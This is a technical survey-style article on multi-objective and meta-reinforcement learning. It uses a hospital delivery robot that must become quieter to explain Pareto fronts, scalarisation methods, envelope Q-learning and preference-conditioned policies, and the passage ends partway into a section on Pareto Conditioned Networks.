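# Meta-reinforcement learning for adapting to objectives added during deployment

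## Agents with several objectives, and what it means to add one

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a number that scores the result, and shifts its behaviour towards whatever scored well. Most practical tasks have more than one thing worth scoring, and multi-objective reinforcement learning keeps those scores separate so that people can decide how much each should count. Once the agent is in use, however, its owners may want something that no score covered during training. Meta-reinforcement learning is one response to this problem. It trains the agent on many tasks so that the agent can learn a further one from little data. *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Beck, Vuorio and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual arrangement, in which an inner loop fits the agent to one task while an outer loop improves the inner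 loop across all of them.

A hospital delivery robot might be trained on two objectives, speed and low battery use. If the night staff complained about the noise a month later, the operator would want the robot to be quiet as well. *Learning Quiet Walking for a Small Home Robot* (Watanabe, Miki et al., 2025) reports that loud walking is one of the main concerns of owners of aibo, Sony's robot dog.

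### Reinforcement learning with one reward

The standard model of such a task is the Markov decision process. At each step the environment is in some state s, which for the robot might consist of its position, speed and battery charge. The agent picks an action a, such as accelerating or turning. The environment then moves to a next state s′ with probability T(s, a, s′), and the agent receives a reward r. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy, π(a|s), which assigns a probability to each action in each state. In current systems the policy is usually a neural network, and training adjusts its parameters θ.

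A single reward matters less than what accumulates. The discounted return from step k onwards is

G_k = r_k + γ r_{k+1} + γ² r_{k+2} + …

where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. Kevin Murphy's overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives an example: with γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives after 15 steps contributes 0.99¹⁵ = 0.86, and after 17 steps only 0.84. A robot with one reward for arriving therefore has some reason to hurry even if nobody rewards speed as such. The value function V^π(s) is the return that the agent can expect from state s if it follows π, and the aim of training is a policy with the highest value.

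Policy-gradient methods pursue that aim directly. The agent runs its policy for an episode, computes the return G_k that followed each action, and updates the parameters:

θ ← θ + η γ^k G_k ∇ log π(a_k|s_k)

The gradient term is the direction to move θ to make the action a_k more probable, and η sets the size of the step. Actions that led to a high return become more likely. Returns vary a lot between episodes, so practical versions subtract from the return a baseline, commonly an estimate of the value function. The update then favours actions that did better than usual.

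The reward affects this update only through G_k. Nothing in the procedure makes the network keep information about quantities that did not affect the reward, such as noise in the robot's case.

### Several rewards and their weights

A multi-objective Markov decision process (MOMDP) has the same states, actions and transition probabilities as an ordinary MDP, but its reward is a vector instead of a single number. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) defines this vector as having one component for each of d ≥ 2 objectives. The robot receives a speed reward and a battery reward at every step, so the value of a policy is also a vector.

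Value vectors cannot always be ranked. Suppose one policy is worth (8, 3) on speed and battery, and another is worth (5, 7). The first is faster and the second uses less battery, so neither is better without more information. (The Pareto front is the set of policies for which no other policy does at least as well on every objective and better on at least one.) Preference weights supply the missing information. They are non-negative numbers that sum to one, and the weighted sum w₁V₁ + w₂V₂ turns each vector into a single number. With equal weights the second policy scores higher, 6.0 to 5.5, but with weights (0.8, 0.2) the first does, 7.0 to 5.4.

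The return is a sum of rewards, so weighting the rewards at every step gives the same result as weighting the final values. For any fixed weights, the MOMDP therefore reduces to an ordinary MDP with the single reward r_w = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂. This reduction fails for users whose preferences no weighted sum can capture, such as those with a hard limit on lateness.

An agent with several objectives may need more than one policy for each objective. Wang (2026), in *Near-Minimax Sample Complexity for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning under Generative Models*, gives a small example with a single state and three actions, worth (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.6). At equal weights, the third action scores 0.6, while the other two, and any random mixture of them, score 0.5. The third action is the best choice whenever the weight on the first objective lies between 0.4 and 0.6, so an agent that had learned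 only the other two would score lower in that range.

Hayes and colleagues argue for keeping rewards separate, even though a weighted sum can reduce them to one. They object to the usual workflow, in which engineers guess a combined reward, train the agent, look at what it does and guess again. This search is partly blind, and it leaves engineers to settle trade-offs that the people affected should decide. It also hides the reasons for a decision. If a household robot breaks a vase, engineers can learn from a single-reward agent only that swerving would have lowered its value by some number. With separate values, they could see that swerving would have slightly raised the chance of bumping into the dog. Some researchers hold that one number can always represent the goal. In *Dynamic Weights in Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Abels, Roijers and colleagues (2018) accept this for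 weighted sums, provided the weights are known beforehand and stay fixed through training and use. Adding an objective after deployment breaks that condition.

### Three changes that pass for a new objective

Depending on what the agent learned earlier, "be quieter" can be any of three requests, which differ greatly in difficulty.

If the makers had included a noise reward in training, alongside speed and battery, the operator would only need to raise the weight on noise. Abels and colleagues study this case under the name "dynamic weights", where the rewards stay the same but their relative importance changes. Most published tests of adaptation in multi-objective agents are of this kind. They are useful for understanding how agents adapt when users change their minds, but are much less informative about the hospital, where noise was never among the rewards.

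An agent can sometimes express a new reward in terms of quantities it already computes. A trained network typically computes features, which are numbers that summarise the current state and action. The robot's features might include its forward speed, its motor current and the jolt at its wheels. If the noise reward equals a weighted sum of these features, the agent lacks only the coefficients. One technique, successor features, stores the discounted total of each feature that each policy is expected to accumulate. As *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) sets out, a policy's value under the new reward is then the sum of its totals, each multiplied by the new coefficient for that feature, and calculating it requires no further training.

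Unlike preference weights, these coefficients can be negative and need not sum to one. Suppose noise simply rose with speed. The noise penalty would then be the speed reward with its sign flipped, which a negative coefficient can express but no preference over speed and battery can. The agent could score all its stored policies for noise at once, but it might not have one that is quiet enough, because they were all learned for the old objectives.

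**A new reward that the agent cannot express.** Suppose the staff mind noise only outside rooms where patients are asleep. Speed, current and jolt do not vary with who is asleep, so no weighted sum of them gives the reward that the operator wants. The robot can still use the closest weighted sum, but that would probably make it somewhat quiet everywhere, so it would be needlessly slow in empty corridors and still too loud outside the rooms of sleeping patients. The guarantee in *Which Features are Best for Successor Features?* (2025), which covers a regularised version of the problem, also requires the reward to be a weighted sum of the features, or in other words to lie in their linear span. For a reward outside that span, the agent has to learn something new. If its sensors do not register occupied rooms, someone also has to enlarge the state.

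Making the aibo robot walk quietly involved changing more than the reward. Footstep noise correlates with the speed at which a foot hits the floor, so Watanabe and colleagues penalised that speed in a simulator. They also gave the policy readings from contact switches in the feet and let it vary the stiffness of the joints. Without a staged schedule, training either failed to converge or produced a robot that stood still. The schedule that worked began with light noise penalties until the robot could walk, then made the penalty on contact speed five times heavier. Average contact speed was 0.123 metres per second, against 0.417 for a baseline policy without these additions. The quietest policy was also the least robust on slopes, whereas the loudest could climb a slope of seven degrees. The experiment is good evidence that the objectives conflict, but it doesn't show how fast a robot already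 in use could adapt, because the policy was trained for quiet walking in the simulator.

All three changes leave the environment's dynamics unchanged. Moving to a building with thick carpets or wearing down a wheel would change the dynamics, because either one alters the transition probabilities T. Hayes and colleagues also distinguish changed preferences from changed dynamics. When only the reward is new, an engineer can rescore the robot's past driving for noise, because the recorded steps are still accurate. After a change in dynamics, those records are misleading, because the same action in the same state now leads somewhere else.

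Wang puts a price on part of this classification, for problems with finitely many states and a simulator that the learner can query at will. Let S be the number of states, A the number of actions, H = 1/(1 − γ) the effective horizon, and ε the loss of value that the user will tolerate. The number of queries needed in the worst case to serve every weighting of m known rewards is, up to smaller logarithmic terms,

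(S A H³ / ε²) × min{S, log(em)}

where e is the base of natural logarithms. Going from two known rewards to three raises log(em) from about 1.7 to 2.1, which is almost nothing. To serve any bounded reward whatever, including ones nobody has thought of, Wang's guarantee needs the factor S instead, and a modest floor plan can have ten thousand states. So a dataset just large enough for every weighting of speed and battery carries no guarantee for noise. The analysis involves no learned features, however, and cannot separate a new reward that the agent can express from one that it cannot. It also counts data alone and ignores the difficulty of training a network.

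### Adding an objective as a research problem

Designers cannot list every objective before training. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, put this down to engineering and cognitive limits, because people care about too many attributes of the world to write them all out, and some, such as the well-being of a community, are very hard to measure. In their model, a machine optimises an objective that includes only some of what a person values, and resources are limited, so more of one attribute leaves less for the rest. If the process settles, every attribute missing from the objective ends at its lowest possible level. By that logic, a robot with rewards only for speed and battery will not give up either to be quieter. The person does better, at least in theory, when free to revise the objective at intervals. Meinert, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Continual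 Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem*, also treat future objectives as impossible to list in advance for an agent that stays in use.

Hayes and colleagues made revising objectives an explicit research problem. Their motivating case is a traffic controller that treats pollution as one objective until a map of the results shows high levels around a school. The objective is then split in two, one for pollution overall and one for pollution in sensitive places. A network that learned only the citywide total cannot recover the school's share from it, so that agent cannot express the school objective as a reward. If its features had tracked pollution by district, new coefficients would have been enough.

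They wrote that the agent should ideally adapt to an added or modified objective without discarding what it has learned, and with minimal regret, meaning that it loses little return while its policy adjusts. They suggested two ways to do this. First, the agent could keep an archive of its experience under the current policy and learn offline from it once someone specifies the new objective, with no further contact with the real environment. For the hospital robot, this means computing a noise reward for each logged step and retraining on the log. This works only if the log contains the variables that noise depends on, and a robot that has always hurried will have recorded very little slow driving to learn from. Second, the agent could identify unusual states during training and invent rewards for them, which would give it a head start if a user later attached an objective to one of those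 states. They proposed both as research directions and reported no experiments on either.

Typical multi-objective methods address an easier problem, because they assume that the objectives stay the same for the agent's whole lifetime (*Continual Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning via Reward Model Rehearsal*, 2024). Meta-learning relaxes this assumption, but Beck and colleagues note that training takes far more data than usual and that the agent may adapt poorly to tasks unlike those it trained on. Quiet driving may be such a task for a robot whose training tasks all concerned speed and battery. *Auction-Based Online Policy Adaptation for Evolving Objectives* (Shabadi, 2026) lets objectives appear and disappear while the agent runs. Each objective has its own small policy, the policies bid for control of the next action, and a new objective adds another policy to the bidding. However,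 the objectives must all come from one family, such as reaching a given place. A robot built this way could accept an extra delivery address at once, but not a noise limit, which belongs to a different family.

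## How trade-offs are represented, and how an added objective changes them

Training a robot on speed and battery use produces many policies, and developers usually keep the ones that trade those two objectives off well. A policy they discard may be the quietest, which matters if noise is added as an objective later. Suppose the hospital robot's training produced four policies, with these values for speed and battery life (higher is better on both): A (10, 2), B (6, 6), C (2, 9) and D (5, 5).

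### Dominance, the front and the convex coverage set

A policy π Pareto-dominates another policy π′ when V_i^π ≥ V_i^π′ for every objective i and V_j^π > V_j^π′ for some objective j. B dominates D because it is faster and easier on the battery. None of the four policies dominates another in any other case, so the Pareto front consists of A, B and C.

The front shows what each objective costs in terms of the other. Going from A to B gives up 4 points of speed for 4 of battery, while going on from B to C gives up another 4 for only 3. (Conflict coefficients try to express this kind of opposition in a single number.)

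Preference weights determine which policy on the front is best. With weight w on speed and 1 − w on battery, A scores 2 + 8w, C scores 9 − 7w, and B scores 6 whatever the weight. C is best when w is below 3/7, B is best from 3/7 to 1/2, and A is best above 1/2. D is never best because it always scores 5, which is less than B.

A convex coverage set contains at least one best policy for every possible choice of weights. In this example, it again consists of A, B and C. Hayes and colleagues distinguish it from the convex hull, which contains every policy that is best for some weights. At w = 1/2, for instance, A and B both score 6, as does any random mixture of the two. The hull includes all of these infinitely many mixtures, but the coverage set can omit them. With finitely many states and actions, a finite coverage set always exists.

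### Putting a number on a set of policies

Researchers often compare training methods by the hypervolume of the sets of policies they produce. With two objectives, each policy covers a rectangle that stretches from a chosen reference point to the policy's values, and the hypervolume is the total area the rectangles cover, counting overlaps once. With (0, 0) as the reference point, C's rectangle is the tallest for speeds from 0 to 2, and its height of 9 gives an area of 18. From 2 to 6, B's height of 6 gives 24, and from 6 to 10, A's height of 2 gives 8, for a total of 50. D's rectangle lies inside B's, so it adds no area.

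The hypervolume depends a good deal on the reference point. Moving that point to (2, 2) shrinks the hypervolume to 16, all of it from B, even though A or C is the best policy for most weights.

Sparsity measures the gaps along a front. A common version sorts the values on each objective, adds up the squared differences between neighbours, and divides the total by the number of policies minus one. The speeds 2, 6 and 10 give 16 + 16, and the battery values 2, 6 and 9 give 16 + 9, so the sparsity is 57/2 = 28.5. Lower is better, but a front whose policies are all clustered in one corner also has low sparsity, so sparsity is hard to interpret without hypervolume.

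Expected utility starts from the users instead. It is the average, over the weights that users might choose, of the best score that the set can offer:

EU = E_w [ max_π w · V^π ]

If every weight between 0 and 1 is equally likely, A, B and C together have an expected utility of 7.64.

These measures can respond very differently to the same change. Removing B lowers the hypervolume from 50 to 34 and raises the sparsity from 28.5 to 113, but the expected utility falls only from 7.64 to 7.63, because B is best for one fourteenth of the weights and never by more than 0.27 points. Losing B hardly matters to users whose preferences are weighted sums, but it matters much more to a user who insists on a battery value of at least 5 and wants as much speed as possible within that limit.

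### What weighted sums can and cannot find

Now let B be slightly worse on battery, at (6, 5). It is still undominated among A, B and C, because it has more battery life than A and more speed than C. But its weighted score is now 5 + w, which matches or beats A's only when w ≤ 3/7 and C's only when w ≥ 1/2. No weight satisfies both, so no weighted sum selects B. A developer who tried different weights would find only A and C, and the user with the battery limit would have to accept C's speed of 2.

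If the robot randomises by tossing a fair coin each night to decide between A and C, its average values are (6, 5.5), which dominates the new B. This works only for a user who cares about averages, because someone who judges each night separately sees either an A night or a C night. *It's a matter of timescale* (Mertens, Alegre and colleagues, 2026) develops this distinction between average and nightly results.

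The coin example illustrates a general result. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Herman and Yu, 2023) proves that weighted sums can reach every point on the Pareto front if the agent may use any stationary randomised policy, meaning one that picks actions at random with probabilities that depend only on the current state. The theorem covers problems with discounted rewards and finitely many states and actions.

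One of their two proofs goes through occupancy. Let ρ(s, a) be the expected discounted number of times that a policy takes action a in state s. The policy's value on objective i is the sum of ρ(s, a) r_i(s, a) over all states and actions, so averaging the occupancies of A and C also averages their values. That average is itself the occupancy of a stationary policy, which takes action a in state s with probability

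π(a|s) = ρ(s, a) / Σ_a′ ρ(s, a′)

So the robot can replace the nightly coin with random choices at each step and get the same expected values. The set of achievable values is therefore convex, meaning that it contains the line segment between any two of its points. At any point on the front of a convex set, we can draw a line (or a plane, with three objectives) that has the entire set on one side. The direction perpendicular to this line or plane gives the weights for which that point is best.

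Researchers had believed for more than a decade that stationary policies produce an irregularly shaped set of values, with gaps, and Lu and colleagues list Hayes and colleagues among those who repeated this. Earlier researchers already knew that mixing whole policies fills the gaps, and Lu and colleagues showed that stationary policies fill them too.

Weighted sums can miss undominated policies when only deterministic policies, which always take the same action in a given state, are allowed. The corners of the convex set are deterministic policies, but the edges between them mostly require randomisation, and other deterministic policies, such as the new B, may lie inside the set. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) confirms this limitation. There are often good reasons to allow only deterministic policies. Hayes and colleagues give the example of patients,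 who would probably object to a random choice of medicine.

Lu and colleagues found that algorithms fall short of what the theorem allows, even with randomisation. Most reinforcement learning methods favour deterministic policies, because a task with a single reward always has a deterministic optimum. The result is also very sensitive to the weight. At w = 7/15, A, C and every mixture of them score the same 5.73, but a slightly larger weight makes A the only winner and a slightly smaller one makes it C, so no weight reliably yields the fair coin flip between A and C. To fix this, Lu and colleagues add to every reward a strongly concave function of the action probabilities, such as entropy, which measures how random the choice is. This rounds off the flat edges, so that nearby weights lead to nearby policies.

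Many later papers rely on the theorem. *A Reward-Free Viewpoint on Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Hung and colleagues, 2026) cites it when adopting weighted sums, although the policy it defines takes the single highest-valued action in each state. Restricting the policy in this way loses nothing if users' preferences are weighted sums, but the theorem does not show that such a policy can reach the rest of the front.

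A related result limits how many policies need to be mixed. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) considers users who always prefer an improvement in one objective if the others stay the same, but whose preferences may otherwise take any form. With K objectives, a mixture of at most K deterministic policies on the Pareto front is optimal for such a user, so adding an objective raises the limit by one.

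### Chebyshev scalarisation

Chebyshev scalarisation is the usual alternative to a weighted sum. It measures how far a policy falls short of the best achievable value on each objective, multiplies each shortfall by a weight, and looks only at the largest result. Qiu and colleagues write it as

TCH_λ(π) = max_i λ_i (V_i* + ι − V_i^π)

where V_i* is the highest value that any policy achieves on objective i, λ_i is the weight, and ι is a tiny positive constant. The best policy is the one with the lowest score.

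In the example with B at (6, 5), the best speed is 10 and the best battery value is 9. A falls short by 0 and 7, B by 4 and 4, and C by 8 and 0. With equal weights, and ignoring ι, the scores are 3.5, 2 and 4, so B is selected because its score is lowest. Qiu and colleagues prove that, as the weights vary, the minimisers include every Pareto-optimal policy, even when only deterministic policies are allowed. The method also gives better control over mixtures. For example, weights of 7/15 on speed and 8/15 on battery select exactly the 50/50 mixture of A and C.

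Because Chebyshev scalarisation counts only the largest weighted shortfall, a dominated policy can tie for first place. The coin falls short by 4 and 3.5, so at equal weights it scores 2, the same as B, although it dominates B. The maximum is also not a sum over time steps, so the developer cannot turn the problem into an ordinary MDP by combining the rewards at each step. Qiu and colleagues avoid this by treating the problem as a contest between the policy and adversarial weights, but their algorithms work only for randomised policies, and they leave the deterministic case open. *Enabling Pareto-Stationarity Exploration in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Hairi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses Chebyshev weights in an actor-critic method, which trains a policy alongside an estimate of its value.

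Adding an objective is also difficult because the formula requires V_i* for it. Someone has to find out how quiet the robot can be before using the formula to weigh noise against speed.

The work described so far covers new weights, or new rules for combining values, on objectives the agent already had. Qiu and colleagues also have a version in which the agent explores once, without being told any preferences, and can then compute a policy for any weights from the data it gathered. This version estimates the known rewards from that data, so it too covers only a change of weights.

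### Adding quietness

Restore B to (6, 6) and suppose that the operator now measures how quiet each policy is.

| Policy | Speed | Battery | Quietness | Equal weights on speed and battery | Equal weights on all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 2 | 1 | 6.0 | 4.3 |
| B | 6 | 6 | 2 | 6.0 | 4.7 |
| C | 2 | 9 | 4 | 5.5 | 5.0 |
| D | 5 | 5 | 8 | 5.0 | 6.0 |

B no longer dominates D, because D is quieter, and D is now the best policy under equal weights. If quietness has weight q and the other two objectives share the rest in any proportion, B scores 6 − 4q and D scores 5 + 3q, so D overtakes B once q exceeds 1/7. Mixing A, B and C, the policies on the old front, can't replace D, because no mixture of them is quieter than C.

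In general, a policy on the old front stays on the front after an objective is added, unless another policy has the same values on every old objective and does better on the new one. Suppose a policy π′ dominates π, a policy on the old front, once the new objective is added. Then π′ does at least as well as π on every old objective. It cannot be strictly better on any of them, because it would then have dominated π before. The two must therefore have the same old values, and π′ must do better on the new objective.

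Adding an objective can bring a previously dominated policy onto the front. This happens if the policy scores higher on the new objective than every policy that dominated it, and no policy with the same scores on the old objectives scores higher on the new one. D joins the front because only B dominated it, and D scores 8 on quietness while B scores 2. If D had also scored 2, B would still dominate it.

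The convex coverage set behaves similarly. A policy that was the only best one for some old weights remains best when the new objective gets a small enough weight, because its lead shrinks gradually. B therefore stays in the set, but it is best only for quietness weights up to 1/7.

Chen, Li and Yao (2016), in *Dynamic Multi-Objectives Optimization with a Changing Number of Objectives*, state as a theorem that when objectives are added, the old front is a subset of the new one. They leave out the exception for ties. If two policies both score (6, 6) on the old objectives but score 2 and 7 on quietness, the second now dominates the first. The trade-off (6, 6) is still available, but one of the policies that achieved it is no longer on the front.

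*Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making* (2024) points out that several solutions can share one point on a front, and Hayes and colleagues note that keeping one policy for each value vector is enough. That is sensible while the objectives stay fixed, but if noise is later added as an objective, the developer may find that they kept a louder policy and discarded a quieter one. Near-ties are probably a bigger problem in practice. A policy that was a hundredth of a point slower than B and otherwise equal on the original objectives would count as dominated, even if it made half the noise.

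The rule also assumes that the old objectives and the available policies stay the same. *A Scalable Benchmark Test Suite for Dynamic Multi-Objective Optimization* (Shang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) shows that common test problems break the first assumption. In one of them, going from two objectives to three changes the same solution's value on the first objective from 0.5 to 0.25. An algorithm tested on it therefore faces a different problem, so its results give little evidence of how it would handle an objective added to an otherwise unchanged one. Something similar would happen if engineers rescaled the battery reward unevenly while adding a noise reward. New sensors break the second assumption by making new policies possible, one of which might dominate B.

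Measured from (0, 0, 0), the four policies now have a hypervolume of 258, compared with 50 before. The old figure is an area and the new one is a volume, so the increase doesn't mean the robot is five times better. Shang and colleagues therefore rescale each objective and divide by the hypervolume of the true front at each stage. In this example, even dividing without rescaling shows the effect of the added objective. A, B and C covered all of the old 50 but cover only 128 of the new 258, so the score of a developer who kept just those three would fall from 100 to 50 per cent. The correction requires knowing the true front, which is possible for a test problem but rarely for a robot.

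### Why keeping only the front is not enough

An archive of A, B and C would have been complete for speed and battery, but it lacks D, the policy the operator now wants. Successor features could not recover D, because they only score policies the agent has kept. If the makers had included noise in training, D would have been on the front from the start. A needed policy can therefore be missing when a reward is added, whether or not the agent can express that reward, but not when only the weights change.

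Most of the research on changing sets of objectives comes from evolutionary optimisation, in which an algorithm improves a population of candidate solutions by varying them and selecting the best. Chen and colleagues ran such an algorithm on a problem with two objectives and then added a third. The solutions still lay close to the new front, but they were crowded along a curve and left most of it empty. The test problem belongs to the family that Shang and colleagues criticise. When an objective is added, Chen and colleagues' own algorithm keeps the old front solutions in one archive and fills a second with random ones. Random candidates are a reasonable source of variety when a solution is a short list of numbers. But a neural network with random parameters is unlikely to get a robot down a corridor, so for a robot the variety has to come from policies that had some training.

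Xiao, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *An Unbounded Archive-based Transfer Strategy for Dynamic Multi-Objective Optimization*, store every candidate that the algorithm generates until the objectives change, because an archive of limited size may discard solutions that would be useful later. On four test problems, their method recovered better after a change than restarting from scratch. However, when a new objective arrives, the algorithm selects the undominated solutions before scoring them on that objective. With the robot's four policies, D would be in the archive, but the algorithm would carry over only A, B and C. Scoring the whole archive before filtering would keep D but require many more evaluations.

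Evaluating candidates on the new objective takes little work in these test problems, because a formula gives each candidate's value. For a robot policy, someone has to run the robot and measure the noise, or estimate it from old logs. Even a full archive may not contain a quiet policy. Training on speed and battery did not favor policies like D, so if D exists at all, it is probably a by-product of that search.

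## One policy that takes preference weights as input

An operator who kept A, B and C could switch between three trained networks as the weights on speed and battery changed. Larger problems need many more networks. *PD-MORL* (Basaklar, Gumussoy and Ogras, 2022) reports that an earlier method stored 263 separate policies, with 2.8 million parameters in total, for one simulated walking task.

A preference-conditioned policy uses one network, π(a|s, w), for all trade-offs, with the preference weights w as an input alongside the state s. Training typically draws new random weights for each episode and uses them to score the agent, so the network learns to drive differently for different weights. Similar weights usually call for similar driving, and with a single network the agent doesn't have to relearn how to take a corner for each set of weights. After training, the operator can change the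 weights even in the middle of a delivery, and the robot's behaviour changes without any update to the network.

Researchers now use such policies to control humanoid robots. *PCHC* (2026) applies the weights only to objectives that users may trade off, and treats the rewards for essential parts of the task separately. *One Policy, Many Styles* (2026) steers a single humanoid policy by changing the weights on a fixed list of objectives. Nearly all the evidence in this section concerns new weights on objectives that were already used in training.

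### Learning a value for each objective

Most of these methods build on Q-learning, which estimates Q(s, a), the return that the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts as well as possible from then on. After each step, the algorithm moves its estimate towards a target,

r + γ max_a′ Q(s′, a′)

which is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action. With several objectives, r and Q become vectors and w becomes an extra input. The simplest design appends the weights to the state, as the reference code for one such method does in *In Search for Architectures and Loss Functions in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024). For each action the network outputs one value per objective, and the agent picks the action with the highest weighted sum, w · Q(s, a, w).

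In *Dynamic Weights in Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Abels and colleagues presented a network of this kind. Their agent had to keep learning while its preference weights changed, so it could become good at the current weights and forget what it had learned for earlier ones. To prevent this, they trained on each stored step twice, once for the current weights and once for weights drawn at random from those the agent had already met. A replay buffer, which holds past steps for training, normally discards the oldest first, so after a long period of valuing speed it contains little slow driving. They therefore added a second buffer that keeps whole episodes, with priority for those whose returns differ most from the rest.

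They tested the networks on Minecart, a game in which a cart collects two kinds of ore and burns fuel, and the weights set the relative value of each ore and of fuel. They measured regret, the gap between the best achievable weighted return and the actual one. When the weights jumped every 50,000 steps, the network with both changes had an average regret of 0.180, against 0.324 for an ordinary network trained only on the current weights. Taking the weights as an input was not enough by itself, since a conditioned network with an ordinary buffer that trained only on the current weights had a regret of 0.347. When the weights drifted continuously, the second buffer made almost no difference, probably because recent experience was already varied.

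### Envelope Q-learning

When that network computes a target for some weights, it searches only the next-state values it has learned for those same weights. *A Generalized Algorithm for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Policy Adaptation* (Yang, Sun and Narasimhan, 2019) introduced envelope Q-learning, which also searches the values learned for other weights.

The agent first draws random weights and acts on them for an episode, with an occasional random action, and stores each step. The algorithm then takes a batch of stored steps and a fresh batch of random weights, and pairs every step with every weight vector. It can reuse steps in this way because the weights influenced which action the agent chose but not what the action led to. For each pair it computes the target

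y = r + γ Q(s′, a′, w′), with a′ and w′ chosen to maximise w · Q(s′, a′, w′)

and adjusts the network to bring Q(s, a, w) closer to y. The search covers every next action and every weight vector w′ in the batch, but it always scores the candidates with w, the weights of the user in question.

Suppose that this user's weights are (0.5, 0.5), the robot has just received the reward (1, 0), and the discount factor is 0.9. The network has two candidates for the next value. One is (2, 2), which it learned for the user's own weights. The other is (6, 1), which it learned for someone who cares mostly about speed. At the user's weights they score 2 and 3.5, so the second wins, and the target is

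(1, 0) + 0.9 × (6, 1) = (6.4, 0.9)

An update restricted to the user's own weights would have produced (2.8, 1.8), which is worth 2.3 to this user instead of 3.65, because the robot had found the better way to drive only while training for other weights.

This works because the values are vectors. If the network had stored only a total for the second user, say 5.5 at weights (0.9, 0.1), that total would not be enough to calculate what the same driving is worth to the first user.

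Yang and colleagues prove that exact updates of this kind converge to the best achievable weighted return for every weight vector. After convergence, the value learned for a user's own weights is already the best for that user, so the wider search can speed up learning but doesn't change the final result.

With a neural network, the updates are only approximate, and the vectors are hard to fit because the best policy can switch abruptly as the preference weights change. Training therefore shifts gradually from matching the whole target vector to matching only its weighted sum. *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets* (Kubo, Nakanishi and Ishii, 2026) avoids the abrupt switches by replacing the weighted sum with a smoothed form of Chebyshev scalarisation. The paper proves that, with finitely many states and actions and under mild conditions, each choice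 of weights then has exactly one best return vector, which changes gradually with the weights.

Yang and colleagues compared envelope Q-learning with their own version of Abels and colleagues' method. One test was a binary tree with 64 fruits at the ends of its branches, scored on six nutrients, where every fruit is the best choice for some weights. On a measure of how many of the best fruits the agent can find, where 1 is perfect, envelope Q-learning scored 0.987 and the other method scored 0.914. In a Super Mario game with five objectives, envelope Q-learning had an average weighted return of 321, compared with 163 for the other method, although the standard deviations were large, at 147 and 78. The two methods almost tied on a small treasure-hunting grid with ten optimal outcomes.

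The wider search may not explain the whole gain. With only one weight vector per update, the published algorithm has no others to search, yet it still scored 0.924 on the tree, against 0.625 for the comparison network. The appendix suggests another cause. The comparison network output a single total for each action, while the envelope network output a vector.

Later comparisons depend heavily on tuning. With default settings, envelope Q-learning found almost no new policies in *Hyperparameter Optimization for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2023). After tuning, it nearly matched untuned GPI-PD, a newer method from *Sample-Efficient Multi-Objective Learning via Generalized Policy Improvement Prioritization* (2023). On a moon-landing task in *On Generalization Across Environments In Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025), envelope Q-learning reached less than half the hypervolume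 of GPI-LS, a simpler relative of GPI-PD that trains next on the weights where it can guarantee the largest improvement.

### Inferring weights that nobody states

Some users can score the agent's behaviour but cannot state their preference weights. For these users, Yang and colleagues keep the trained network fixed and search for the weights. The algorithm starts with a guess, runs the policy with weights sampled near that guess, and shifts the guess towards the samples that earned more reward. It learns only a handful of numbers, so a few episodes can be enough.

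On the fruit tree, after 15 episodes of a task that rewarded only protein, the guessed weight for protein was 0.96. In the tasks for vitamins and for minerals, the right nutrient ended with a weight of 0.75. Super Mario was harder, and after 100 episodes in each of five variants, the right objective had the largest weight in only three. In the variant that rewarded only defeating enemies, the guessed weight was 0.39 for coins and 0.23 for enemies.

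The procedure cannot add an objective, even though it needs only a score. If the hospital's operator scored the robot for quietness, the algorithm could still search only over weights on speed and battery. In the earlier example, it would end at C, which scores 4 for quietness, because no such weights select D, which scores 8.

In the tests above, the hidden reward was always one of the training objectives, so this gap could not appear. Yang and colleagues came closest to testing an added objective when they used Super Mario's own game score as the reward. The search settled on weights of 0.37 for forward progress and 0.23 for saving time. These weights fit a common human strategy, but they don't show how close the agent came to the highest possible score.

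### PD-MORL

Weighted sums can mislead when objectives use very different scales. Basaklar and colleagues give an example in which one objective runs from 0 to 1 and another from 1 to 10. At weights (0.9, 0.1), an action worth (0.9, 1) scores 0.91 and an action worth (0.1, 10) scores 1.09. The second action scores higher, although the user apparently cares far more about the first objective.

PD-MORL multiplies each score by the cosine similarity between the weights and the values, which is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction and falls as they diverge. The scores become 0.68 and 0.13, so the agent chooses the first action. But it no longer maximises the weighted sum, so a user who meant the weights literally would get the wrong action. Rescaling the rewards before training would avoid that problem where their ranges are known.

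The best outcomes rarely line up exactly with the weights, so PD-MORL first trains for each objective alone and for equal weights, then uses the results to correct the directions it compares. On a fruit tree with 128 fruits, its hypervolume was 78 per cent larger than envelope Q-learning's. On the walking task, it beat the method with 263 policies by 12 per cent, with about an eighth as many parameters. It did worse than that method on a hopping robot, where the preliminary training went badly. The equal-weights solution scored (1227, 1310), and both single-objective solutions beat it on both objectives.

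*GraphAllocBench* (2026), a set of resource-allocation problems, supports the ranking of the two methods. After separate tuning for each problem, PD-MORL scored 0.96 and envelope Q-learning 0.40 on the first normalised measure for one of the harder problems.

### Asking for a return instead of giving weights

Weighted sums also miss some undominated policies, such as the version of B at (6, 5) that no weights on speed and battery could select. *Pareto Conditioned Networks* (Reymond, Bargiacchi and Nowé, 2022) lets the user ask for such a result directly. Its network takes the state, a desired return for each objective and a desired number of steps. If the user asks for (6, 5) and the first step earns (1, 0), the desired return for the rest of the episode becomes (5, 5) and the desired number of steps falls by one.

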